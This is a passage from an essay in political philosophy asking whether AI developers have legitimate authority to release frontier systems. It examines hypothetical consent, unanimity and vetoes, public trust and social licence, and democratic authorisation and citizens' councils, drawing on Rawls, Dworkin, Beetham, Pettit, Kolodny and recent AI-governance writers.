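Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people *would* agree to under specified conditions. Immanuel Kant treated the social contract as a test that a law passes only if everyone could have consented to it. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be translators or customers might allow automatic translation, but they would have reason to demand decent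 support for the translators.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) illustrates the objection with a gardener. If I promise him $25 to weed my garden, he can demand the money when he has finished. If he weeds it without asking, he can't demand the money on the grounds that I would have agreed, even if I would have. Dworkin allowed that people's good reasons for agreeing to a rule may also make it fair to enforce the rule, but in his view the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

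Stark accepts that hypothetical consent creates no obligation and gives nobody a right to enforce anything, but she thinks it can still show that political principles are legitimate, by which she means justified. Her example in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* is a rule in the card game Hearts that nobody may play a heart on the first trick. If the players never agreed to this rule, one of them can't impose it mid-hand. But good players would have agreed to it, because it makes the game depend more on skill and less on the deal, and their hypothetical agreement shows that the rule is fair. Showing that anyone must obey requires a further argument, such as Rawls's appeal to a natural duty to support just institutions.

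Dworkin's supporters can reply that the rule was fair already, so imagining the agreement was unnecessary. Stark answers that the rule is reasonable *because* suitable players would choose it, and that no separate standard of reasonableness exists. She acknowledges that her argument assumes both that people have equal moral worth, so nobody may coerce others for their own ends, and that neither God nor nature supplies an independent standard of justice. Anyone who rejects the second assumption can still raise Dworkin's objection.

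Simmons argues that theories of hypothetical consent confuse justification with legitimacy. His dispute with Stark is partly verbal, since she uses "legitimate" for roughly what he calls "justified", but the distinction matters for AI. Suppose reasonable people would accept a rule that a company may release a frontier system once independent testers have found the risk small and a fund exists to compensate anyone it harms. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't entitle a company to choose its own testers, to act as if the rule were in force before anyone has adopted it, or to release a model on the grounds that everyone would have agreed.

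It may also be impossible to say what all reasonable people would accept. Stone and Mittelstadt raise this problem for Rawls's related idea of public reason, which requires people to justify power with reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. Rawls meant the idea mainly for constitutional fundamentals, such as equal political rights. Decisions about AI often concern details that reasonable people disagree about, such as how much bias or risk to tolerate. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that agreement may be possible if a system has become part of society's basic structure, or if the people it affects share many beliefs, as members of a profession may.

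Hypothetical consent is most persuasive when nobody can ask the person concerned. The philosopher David Enoch, who defends its moral significance, describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent, and the thought that she would give it if she could seems to help justify treating her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this case from appeals to what fully rational people would accept, or to what real people would have accepted if pressed. It suggests that only the patient's case is really a justification by consent, because the other two appeals amount to arguing that an arrangement is good or acceptable. A developer can rarely compare the public to the patient, because the public can answer, and a company that spends months preparing a release has time to ask at least some of the people it will affect.

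David Estlund's theory of "normative consent" goes further and holds that a refusal sometimes doesn't count because refusing would be wrong. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) gives the example of someone who needs my car to get urgent medical help. I may have a duty to say yes, and if so, the theory treats me as bound as if I had, even if I refuse. Estlund used the idea to defend the authority of democracies. A developer could try to extend it by arguing that people have a duty to accept a small risk when a new system would save many lives. That argument would rest mostly on the duty to help and, as with Wellman's argument, the developer would have to show that nobody else could provide the help.

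### A veto for everyone

The most direct way to get consent is to ask everyone affected and go ahead only if they all say yes. Medicine does something like this with one patient at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that requiring informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto over some treatments, even against the will of many expert physicians.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks whether the same requirement could apply to AI. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising bridge. He remarks that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked very few or none of the world's eight billion people about releasing GPT-5. Häggström worries that advanced AI could kill everyone, but the problem of consent also arises with much smaller risks.

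Häggström takes up a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson's work on engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, a single refusal can stop a project, so projects that affect many people become practically impossible. If some people lack a veto, some will bear the project's effects without having consented. Hansson thinks calling the second arrangement informed consent is inappropriate, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

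Even overwhelming support would rarely produce unanimity in a large group. Suppose that each person agrees to a project with probability 0.999, independently of everyone else. The probability that all *n* people agree is 0.999 raised to the power *n*. This is about 99 per cent for ten people, 37 per cent for 1,000, and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. On average, ten of the 10,000 people would refuse, defeating a project that the other 9,990 supported. For a million people to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

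People don't decide independently. Neighbours persuade one another, which tends to concentrate refusals in some groups and makes unanimity more likely than the formula suggests. But a veto gives even people with no objection a reason to refuse, because they can demand payment for agreeing.

A patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop other patients from having it, but someone who vetoed a new AI system would be deciding for everyone who wanted to use it. Hansson also objected that nobody can say precisely whom a large project will affect, and that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have helped develop the alternatives. Häggström agrees that the medical model doesn't fit, but he thinks AI companies still need collective consent through democratic means.

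Individual consent remains possible where a company or public body can treat people separately. Hansson accepted that it could apply to a company's relations with its own customers and employees. A hospital can let each patient choose whether AI software reads their scan, and keep a radiologist available for those who decline. But it can't give the same patients a choice about whether criminals use AI to attack its computers.

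## Arguments that public trust confers authority

A developer that could never get everyone's consent might still have most people's trust, without having to ask each of them or losing it because one person doubts. People who appeal to trust may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that trust constitutes legitimacy, so a company has the right to decide something because the public trusts it to. A weaker claim is that something else gives the company this right, and public trust is evidence that the company has it. The weakest is that trust is useful, because people cooperate with organisations they trust and resist the ones they don't.

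Everyday authority fits the two weaker claims, that trust makes authority easier to exercise and is evidence of competence, better than the stronger claim that trust confers authority. Parents' trust in a head teacher makes a school easier to run and is some evidence that she is good at her job. But she is in charge because the governors appointed her, and the caretaker would not become head if the parents trusted him more.

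### Locke, Weber and Beetham

Locke's government by consent is also a kind of trust, which people can take back if their rulers betray its purpose. Pettit contrasts Thomas Hobbes's view that an assembly could transfer its sovereignty to a monarch with Locke's view that a majority could always take power back by rising up.

Trust in Locke's sense is an arrangement, not an attitude. If a woman wants someone to hold money for her children, her complete confidence in a cousin doesn't make him a trustee. He becomes one when she gives him the money to hold for them, even if she feels nervous about it. So Locke's account doesn't show that a company gains authority by winning people's confidence. Somebody would also have to give it the power, and AI developers get their power by building models.

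The picture is more helpful for understanding how authority ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers of Locke, such as Hanna Pitkin, think he didn't make consent necessary for legitimacy and treated its absence only as a sign of illegitimacy. On that reading, people's refusal to go along with a government is evidence that the government has gone wrong.

Max Weber, whose work underlies the descriptive sense of legitimacy, found three main reasons people believe a regime is legitimate: long tradition, faith in a leader, and confidence in the legality of the rules. An AI company is too new to rely on tradition, but its supporters may have faith in a famous founder or in its published safety policy. Weber wanted to explain why some social orders are so stable, and he thought that belief in an order steadies people's behaviour more than self-interest or habit does.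 This supports the claim that trust is useful, but not that it gives anyone a right. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Arthur Applbaum's view that Weber knew the difference but his later readers blurred it.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster", even for social science. He argues that if legitimacy is only belief, a government can get it through good public relations. By that reasoning, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 because their publicity was poor, not because anything was wrong with how they ruled. Beetham adds that social scientists who think this way will always be surprised when people take to the streets.

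In Beetham's alternative account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules, and the subordinates have shown their consent through recognised actions, such as voting or swearing allegiance. To justify the rules, people must be able to point to a proper source of authority, suitable qualities in those who hold power, and a general interest that the arrangement serves. Public benefit is therefore one of several conditions for legitimacy.

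In 1991, Beetham illustrated the role of shared beliefs with Britain's electoral system. He argued that it was losing legitimacy because its results matched the votes less and less well, in a society that believed elections should be representative. People's beliefs had not changed, and the weakening began before they publicly acknowledged it. Something similar could happen to an AI developer. Suppose people trust a company because they assume independent experts test its models, but the company picks the testers and can suppress their reports. People would report plenty of trust in a poll, but on Beetham's account the company's legitimacy would already be weak. He thought that asking people whether they believe a power is legitimate was the wrong way to assess its legitimacy.

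Beetham's account still doesn't settle who has a right to rule. He judges power by the beliefs of the society where it is exercised, so hereditary rule could count as legitimate in a society that believed the well-born had superior qualities. Beetham accepts this because he is writing as a social scientist and leaves universal standards to philosophers.

### Acceptance as a source of authority

Two recent philosophers have tried to give people's actual attitudes the moral weight that Weber didn't claim for them. Greene (2014), in *Legitimacy and democracy*, argues that a political order becomes more legitimate as more of its subjects accept it because of how well it governs them. A government falls short if it rules well over unwilling people, or if its subjects put up with it only from fear. Her reason is that people who willingly accept being ruled keep a kind of freedom that unwilling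 subjects lose, an idea she finds in Plato's *Laws*. She thinks democracies are legitimate because their institutions respond to people's approval and disapproval, and put this responsiveness ahead of other improvements in welfare.

In *When Are Markets Illegitimate?*, Greene (2020) applies a similar test to markets rather than the state, which makes it easier to extend to companies. She holds that an institution's legitimacy has an objective part, delivering the value it promises, and a subjective part, being seen by the relevant audience to deliver it. The goods promised by markets include not only wealth but also the diffusion of power, freedom of association, discretion over one's own resources, and the esteem that comes from contributing something others value. The law should secure all of these without sacrificing one for the rest. A market in frontier AI could make a country much richer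 and still fail this test if two or three companies held most of the power. It could also fail if the gains were real but people couldn't see them.

Greene's view joins trust to benefit, and so avoids the weaknesses of relying on either alone. But it doesn't deal well with minorities who reject a system. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients accept an AI system because it has improved their care, and that the other 20 per cent reject it because it often misdiagnoses people like them. The system seems to meet Greene's standard, yet it's hard to see how the majority's acceptance could give the company deploying it a right over the other patients.

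Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, avoids this problem by looking at each person's attitude separately. Song starts from the political scientist David Easton's distinction between two kinds of support. People give *specific support* to those in power in return for benefits they think they are getting. They give *diffuse support* to the political system itself, and this support can survive policies they dislike. Song uses "affirmation" to mean diffuse support that comes from a conviction that the system is just. Ruling is what states do, so someone who affirms a state affirms its rule, and in Song's view can't then resist that rule without contradiction.

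Affirmation doesn't require a promise or any other act, so it isn't the same as consent. But it must be free, as consent must, and people can end their obligation by withdrawing it whenever they like. Song reports that in the United States diffuse support has historically been above 90 per cent on typical measures. If such support is enough to license a state, Song can agree with John Simmons that only something voluntary creates political obligations, without having to conclude that almost every state is illegitimate.

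However, it is doubtful that a favourable attitude amounts to permission. A homeowner may think her neighbour's fence design is excellent and still object when he builds the fence on her land without asking. Song could reply that people who affirm a state approve of being ruled, not only of the results. Similarly, if the homeowner had been happy for her neighbour to build without asking, her complaint would be inconsistent. But it is less clear that this inconsistency would give him a right to the land.

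Benefit has a smaller role here than in Greene's theory. Serving everyone well may be part of why people consider a system just, but gratitude for benefits received is only specific support. Song also says that liking a brand, a charity or a sports team gives it no rights over its supporters, because ruling people isn't part of what such organisations do. Admiration for a chatbot or its maker would presumably confer no such rights either. A developer could instead argue that citizens who affirm their political system also accept its decision to leave releases to companies. The developer's authority would then depend on whether the legislature had actually decided this, and the public's trust in the developer would be irrelevant.

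### Recognition and the social licence

Abiri argues that AI systems may not gain people's trust by performing well, although some people expect them to, and that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. As with social media, people also want to know who made the rules, why, and how they can challenge a decision. If a system correctly rejects a benefit claim but nobody can explain why, the decision will look arbitrary to the claimant.

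Companies have tried to meet these demands by imitating public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post, publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks that such procedures can make the use of power less arbitrary, but that they don't explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech in the first place. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies hold consultations that give nobody a real voice. (His own proposal is for the public to write the rules that AI models follow.)

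An argument about what the public accepts can't show that a benevolent AI's operators would lack the right to run it. It does show that distrust reduces the AI's benefit, because a system that people avoid or sabotage does less good than one they cooperate with. A forecast of public benefit that ignores distrust will therefore be too optimistic.

Businesses usually call this kind of acceptance a *social licence*. The phrase comes from mining, where a company may have every permit it needs and still find local people blocking the road to its mine. No office issues a social licence, and a company can lose it while its legal permits remain in force. Frazier (2026) argues in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the leading AI developers' licence is already under strain, citing opposition to data centres and doubts that most people will share in the gains. Frazier warns that a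 mass movement against AI becomes more likely the longer developers ignore the problem, and suggests a randomly chosen citizens' council to give the public a say.

The word "licence" is a little misleading. An ordinary licence comes from someone entitled to refuse it, whereas people who block a road can stop a project whether or not they have the right to. It is also unclear who could issue a licence for an AI model. The neighbours of a mine or a data centre can bargain with the company over noise, water and jobs, but a model's effects aren't confined to one place. A town that welcomes a data centre can't accept those effects on behalf of hospital patients in another country.

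A social licence is still useful to the public as well as to companies. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that an organisation that needs public support has a reason to behave in ways the public will accept, and that campaigners can exploit this. Their examples are the campaigns against sweatshop labour in the supply chains of Nike and Apple. The benefit in these cases comes from the threat of losing trust, which a public that trusted companies unconditionally could not make.

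### Trust in the wrong companies

If public trust made power legitimate, Volkswagen, Enron and Wells Fargo would each have held their power rightfully until their misconduct became public, and the people who exposed the fraud would have destroyed a legitimate power. It seems much more accurate to say that these people showed the trust was a mistake.

These cases do less damage to the claim that trust is evidence, because evidence can be good without being perfect. Stone and Mittelstadt accept public belief as a rough guide to whether power is rightful. How good a guide it is depends on how much more often people trust companies that deserve it than companies that don't. Suppose that half of all companies are trustworthy, and that the public trusts 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. Then two-thirds of the companies that people trust are trustworthy, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) =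 0.67. If advertising raises the 40 per cent to 80, the proportion falls to half, the same as among all companies, and trust is no longer evidence that a company is trustworthy.

Simmons raises the problem of manufactured trust against every theory that derives legitimacy from attitudes. On such a theory, a state could increase its own legitimacy by indoctrinating its citizens, or enjoy legitimacy only because they were badly mistaken about it. Song replies that consent has the same problem and the same solution, since neither consent nor affirmation is binding when obtained by trickery or manipulation. *Critical Responsiveness* proposes a related filter that would discount people's support for their rulers according to how they came to believe in the rulers' legitimacy.

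Both answers seem right in principle, but they make trust much harder to use as a basis for authority, because anyone who relies on it has to investigate where it came from. Its sources will often be mixed. A customer may trust a developer because its product has worked well for a year, because she has seen its advertisements, and because its chatbot gave her a reassuring answer when she asked about the company. Only the first is good evidence, and it is more about the product than about how the company makes decisions that affect other people.

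Trust in an institution can also be weaker evidence of its legitimacy when people depend on it. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research suggesting that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider its legitimacy and the more readily they overlook its misconduct. They expect automated decision systems to benefit from this, especially when the systems belong to platforms that people already rely on. Seeming objective may protect such systems further, and commercial secrecy makes them hard to check. Social media doesn't fit this argument well, because people came to distrust the companies while still depending on their platforms. But that distrust took years to develop, and by then leaving had become difficult.

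### Whether trustworthiness is enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is the wrong aim. Trust in a swindler is worse than no trust at all. What matters is that people trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, so organisations should try to be trustworthy and give people evidence that they can use to judge for themselves. For Mythos, that would have meant publishing the false-alarm rate. (How people without technical training can use such evidence is a further problem.)

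Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, criticise the European Union's "Trustworthy AI" framework and similar schemes for treating trust as something engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. An explanation that satisfies a regulator may mean nothing to the person it concerns, and people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination can have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every standard. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought in which people become persons through their relationships with others, Amugongo and colleagues want developers to work with communities over many years. A long relationship gives people many chances to see whether a developer keeps its promises, but it can also get them into the habit of not checking.

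Even a company that fully deserved trust might lack authority, as an excellent surgeon does until the patient agrees.

Pettit argues for the same conclusion about rulers, distinguishing a merely benevolent ruler from a virtuous one. A benevolent ruler may be kind because he wants history to remember him well, and may stop if he no longer cares about that, whereas a virtuous ruler would stay kind. This distinction matters to Daniel Bell's defence of an idealised Chinese system, in which officials earn power by proving their ability and virtue. Pettit agrees that virtue is more dependable, but argues that the subjects would still depend on their rulers' goodwill. In the same way, a company that is careful because its staff care about safety is more dependable than one that is careful because safety sells. But the staff who care can leave, and the company's investors can replace the management.

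People who freely trust such a company still depend on it. Pettit draws a comparison with ancient Rome, where a foreigner could agree to become a slave in return for being taken to live in the city. Even if the foreigner agreed more or less voluntarily, he was under a master's power afterwards.

Pettit raises two objections to replacing rulers, whose goodwill can change, with a robot that has no will and is designed to do whatever its citizens might wish. First, he doubts that the robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed, though this doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2019. Second, however capable the robot is, later generations will live under the will of whoever installed it unless people can decide whether to keep it. A developer faces the same problem even if its model follows fixed principles, because the developer wrote the principles and can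 rewrite them.

Pettit's argument depends heavily on the risk that virtue will fail. Harvard Magazine's *Legitimate Leadership?* describes an example of Applbaum's without that risk, in which a monarch rules with absolute wisdom and leaves her subjects free in everything except politics. Applbaum still considers her illegitimate because her subjects have no say in who rules them. An instrumentalist will deny that she is illegitimate and ask what her subjects are missing. The likely answer is a share in running their own society, which some people value a great deal and others would happily give up for good government.

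### Four cases

An example shows where these theories and the earlier ones disagree. Suppose a company's AI system decides how soon patients across a region can see a specialist. No law forbids this, but the patients never agreed to it, can't opt out and have no control over the company. The system is *beneficial* if it improves care overall without treating anyone unfairly. The company is *trusted* if most patients believe it has the right to run the system because the system serves them well.

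| Theory | Trusted and beneficial | Trusted but not beneficial | Beneficial but not trusted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume: usefulness | Some claim to authority | None | Some claim to authority | None |
| Raz: helping people act on their reasons | Yes, if patients can know that it helps | No | Yes, if patients could find out that it helps | No |
| Simmons: actual consent | No | No | No | No |
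| Weber: belief (descriptive legitimacy only) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beetham: rules, shared beliefs and acts of consent | Partly, as nobody has shown consent | Weak, even if nobody has noticed | Partly, if patients' own beliefs would justify it | Weak or none |
| Greene: value delivered and recognised | Yes, to the degree that patients accept it | No | No | No |
| Song: affirmation of a political system | No | No | No | No |
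| Pettit: equally shared control | No | No | No | No |

When the company is trusted but its system does no good, only Weber's theory clearly counts the company's authority as legitimate, and by that he means only that the patients believe it is. None of the philosophers in the table thinks that trust alone confers a right.

The disagreement is sharpest when the system is beneficial but not trusted. Suppose patients wrongly believe the company sells their medical records. Raz's theory could still give the company authority, since the patients would do better by accepting its decisions and could discover this by reasonable inquiry. On Greene's view, the company has no authority until it persuades them. That seems too strict if the distrust rests on a rumour the company has already disproved, but reasonable if the company has refused to let anyone inspect its records.

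Winning the patients over would change Greene's and Weber's verdicts, but not Simmons's, Song's or Pettit's. Simmons would require each patient to agree. Song's verdict could change if a state that the patients affirmed took over the system. Pettit's could change if the patients gained an equal share of control over it.

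## Arguments for democratic authorisation and control

Democratic authorisation is permission given through a procedure in which those affected have an equal say. It gives the public an equal share of control, which a company cannot do merely by behaving well. Suppose a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to let an AI system allocate its public housing. The 4,000 did not consent to the system but have to live with it. Defenders of democracy need to explain why these residents have less to complain about than if the software company had made the decision.

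### Equality in place of unanimity

One explanation comes from the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, whose work Stone and Mittelstadt apply to automated decisions. People who live together have conflicting interests, so any set of rules will sometimes stop each of them from doing what they want. On this view, the problem is unequal power, where some people make decisions that others have to accept. The 4,000 residents lost the vote, but nobody's opinion counted for more than theirs. If the company had decided, its directors would have had power over the residents that the residents did not have over them, even if the result had been the same.

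Majority rule and a unanimity rule both give everyone the same vote. Majority rule favours neither side, while a unanimity rule favours people who are content with the status quo, because any one of them can veto a change.

Kolodny and Viehoff's argument is called relational because it concerns people's standing relative to one another. Stone and Mittelstadt stress that it doesn't guarantee good or fair results. This protects it from the complaint that voters sometimes choose badly, but the argument alone doesn't show that the town should vote. Tossing a coin would also give all the residents equal influence, because none of them would have any. The argument needs a further reason for voting, such as the residents' knowledge of what is wrong with their housing.

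People can also have equal votes but unequal influence, for example if the company pays for most of the campaign leaflets. Another difficulty is that elected representatives have more say than the people who elect them. Kolodny proposes tying representatives to voters through fair elections, clear policy programmes that bind the winners, and ways to contest decisions afterwards. No existing democracy fully meets this standard. Stone and Mittelstadt follow Viehoff in treating legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a vote somewhat distorted by wealth can still confer some legitimacy.

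Voters don't have to settle technical questions. A legislature decides how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, then leaves the insurer to set each premium. Stone and Mittelstadt want legislatures and regulators to treat AI the same way. The town could require the housing system to put homeless families first and allow appeals, and let engineers choose the model.

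### Pettit's control theory

Pettit wants people to share power equally because otherwise somebody else's will dominates them. He rejects Rousseau's proposal that the people form a single "general will" and command the state to carry it out. The minority don't share the majority's will in any obvious sense, so the state would still dominate them. The majority may not even have a consistent will. Suppose three voters agree that a company should release a model only if it is both safe and useful. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but useless, and Cara thinks it is useful but unsafe. Two of them think the model is safe and two think it is useful, but two vote against releasing it.

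Pettit wants citizens to control the state rather than command it. He imagines someone who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad and so gives their passport to a friend, with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over one Friday, the friend interferes with the traveller but doesn't dominate them, because the traveller set the terms. Citizens can't each set their own terms for the state, since it governs all of them, and they will never agree unanimously on shared terms. So Pettit requires that everyone have equal access to the system that constrains the state, and that the constraints be acceptable to anyone willing to live with others as an equal.

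Some of these constraints come from public argument. People who disagree about the minimum wage still have to appeal to considerations their opponents recognise, such as fairness or efficiency, and these gradually become standards that rule out many policies. But Pettit argues that even a ruling committee that always respected the standards would dominate people if nothing forced it to do so. The safeguards he lists include competitive elections, limits on the influence of money, independent auditors, courts, the media and street protest. An AI company's safety board would be in the same position as this committee, however conscientious its members, unless outsiders could overrule it.

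Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people have enough control if they can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck and have no reason to resent it as the work of a will they don't control. Suppose a regulator answerable to voters licenses a hacking model after open hearings, and a criminal uses the model against a hospital. The patients will blame the criminal, but they could regard the licensing decision as bad luck. If the company that made the model had decided alone to release it, they would have good reason to resent the decision. The test is harder to meet when the same people keep losing. Translators who were outvoted on one release after another, for example, could reasonably suspect that more than luck was involved.

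Pettit and Kolodny also differ over who can hold objectionable power. Kolodny worries about individuals who stand above other individuals, whereas Pettit thinks an organisation can dominate people even when none of its officials is free to act differently. On Pettit's account, an AI company could be dominating the public even if no single manager was, for example when its managers believe that investors and rivals leave them no choice about releasing a model.

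### Objections to wider participation

Lazar asks in *Lecture I* (2024) on what basis AI companies should consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. One possible reply is that they need no special authorisation. Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), raises five objections to calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

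He argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation. That need arises when something coerces people, pervades their lives or organises cooperation among them, and AI does these things only as part of institutions that already need legitimation, such as tax offices. He also argues that wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and takes time and money, which the most marginalised people have least of. He adds that the public may be morally short-sighted and overlook serious problems. He thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it, such as discriminatory hiring software, and would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

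In reply to the claim about legitimation, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that coercion isn't the main issue. The courts were already coercing defendants before they adopted COMPAS, but Northpointe's power was new and needed its own justification. They seem right about COMPAS, but they largely agree with Himmelreich about the remedy, because they too want existing legislatures and regulators to provide it.

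Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) point out in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that social networks and search engines have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so the companies can't claim that an older, legitimate institution already had those effects. They also deny that existing law makes democratic participation unnecessary. Officials in Dutch municipalities, for example, have developed algorithms without any policy decision by elected politicians. And a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean voters had decided that employers may replace translators with AI that watermarks its text.

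The reasoning in the watermark example needs a limit, because laws don't address most of what people do. No legislature voted to let word processors replace typists, and few people think the makers of word processors needed such a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman supply a limit by asking for further democratic decisions only where a system has a dominating influence on people's lives. But they leave somewhat open how much influence counts as dominating, and many disputes about particular AI systems will depend on that threshold.

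Wielinga and Buijsman warn that a company can exploit marginalised people by asking for their advice and using it mainly to sell its product more smoothly. They suggest paying participants and involving them more in governing a system than in designing it. They expect that a process giving real weight to disadvantaged groups would reduce discrimination, and they think people are owed a hearing even when it doesn't improve the result. A simple majority vote wouldn't be enough, since the majority could ignore the people the software treats unfairly.

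*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight "traps", or sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. It accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but asks critics not to dismiss it too early. Zimmermann's essay for a general audience, *How to really democratize AI*, answers two common doubts. The first is that democracies decide badly. Zimmermann replies that control by corporate boards is worse, and that the cure is to strengthen the journalists and activists who inform the public. The second is that democratic control of AI is impossible, to which Zimmermann replies that believing this helps to make it true.

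Zimmermann gives the example of German police forces, which use software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData that hide its origin. Voters can't object to a contract they have never heard of, so publicising contracts before officials sign them is a modest and practical form of control. The claim that boards decide worse than democracies is less secure. It probably depends on the decision, and a board might well be better at judging whether a model is ready for release. Kolodny and Viehoff's argument doesn't need this claim, because it applies to the board's power even if the board decides well.

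### Combining expert and public judgement

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the narrower question of who should choose the values that guide an AI model's behaviour. They compare leaving the choice to ethics experts with leaving it to the people affected.

Supporters of democracy sometimes argue that large groups make better choices. Condorcet's jury theorem gives this idea a mathematical form. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right option, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is 40 per cent, the majority in the group of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are seldom independent, and that experts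 could vote too. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, while many people favour democracy because they doubt that anyone can establish the right answer in ethics.

The alternative is to argue that experts who impose their values on everyone else coerce them. Steingrüber and Baum say that this argument has to show four things:

- a model's values can coerce its users;
- such coercion would be unjustified;
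- a democratic procedure would justify it;
- experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

They find difficulties with all four. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher yourself, but it might if shops accepted orders only from that assistant. Experts could therefore prevent much of the coercion by making sure people can choose between several different models. Democratic procedures also rest on values, such as the equality of voters, that some of the people affected may reject. If only a vote can justify imposing values, it is unclear what justifies the rules of the vote.

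Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them. For instance, the public might list the considerations that matter to them, and experts might add any they had missed. The argument from coercion applies differently to deployment, because a choice of several models does not help outsiders such as the hospital's patients.

### Who writes a model's rules

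Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides the feedback that the model receives. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, credits the company with making the system less opaque by letting outsiders read and criticise the principles, although the reasons for a particular answer may remain hidden. But Abiri argues that a company that writes the principles alone, even if it publishes them, is asking the public to trust it with political choices, and that its rules don't come from any self-governing community.

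Abiri proposes that the public draft a constitution through hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies, and that the law require, or at least strongly encourage, training every frontier model in the country on it. He calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that such training makes models follow the constitution's principles. It would also settle only how a model should behave, not whether the country wants anyone to build or release it.

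A citizens' council could take up that decision, and Frazier proposes selecting its members by lottery. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, much prominent work on AI and democracy likewise focuses on random selection and reasoned debate, and AI companies have funded research along these lines. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that randomly selected citizens who meet for a limited time to discuss a public question can reach democratically legitimate conclusions.

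A council of ordinary people chosen by lottery would have time to hear evidence that most voters never see, and would be harder to capture than a company's advisers. But in a country of 50 million adults, each person would have only a one in 500,000 chance of a seat on a council of 100, and once the members were chosen, they would have nearly all the influence. Pettit denies that choosing rulers by lottery is enough to make their power legitimate, because everyone else would still live under a will they don't control. A council would meet this objection better if it advised an elected legislature that had to respond publicly to its advice than if it had the final word.

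### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. They wanted the ban to stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably.

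The signatories made both conditions necessary. The ban would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want to live alongside it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists were divided. The signatories aren't committed to the two conditions being sufficient together, since someone could accept both and still ask who would own the system.

An instrumentalist might ask why the public should be able to refuse a safe system that could cure diseases. A supporter of the Statement can answer that even a safe system could change who does society's work and who makes its decisions, and that people have a claim to decide on such changes together. A democrat might instead ask why scientists should be able to stop something the public wants. The best answer is probably that a majority can accept a danger for itself but has a weaker claim to accept it on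 behalf of children and the people it outvoted.

The Statement's "buy-in" condition is important but vague. Buy-in could mean a favourable attitude, which a poll can measure, or a decision, which requires a procedure. People who answer polls, including those on the Statement itself, give an opinion without deciding anything, and many would think harder if their answer had consequences. If approval of a company doesn't authorise it to act, approval of superintelligence doesn't authorise anyone to build it. The condition is more defensible if buy-in means a public decision, such as a law passed after an election in which the parties had set out their positions.

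"Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but the idea of an equal say doesn't determine how much more. If a country required two-thirds support and 60 per cent were in favour, the other 40 per cent would prevail, so each opponent's vote would in effect count for more than each supporter's. People usually defend such a rule on the grounds that some decisions are hard to reverse. This argument is persuasive if a mistake could be catastrophic, but delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a treatment arrives.

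Whether the public can reverse its decision depends partly on the technology. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled. If a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, a later vote can't get them back. Pettit's theory requires continuing control, and a single vote for an irreversible release gives the public much less of it than a vote for a licence that comes up for renewal every year. People too young to vote at the time would have no say in the irreversible release.

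### Voters in one country

The town's residents could decide about their housing system because it affected hardly anyone else, whereas a frontier model may affect people everywhere. If 60 per cent of Americans approved a release, that would be about 200 million people, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the world's population. They might authorise the company on behalf of other Americans, but they can't waive a Kenyan patient's claim to safety any more than customers can.

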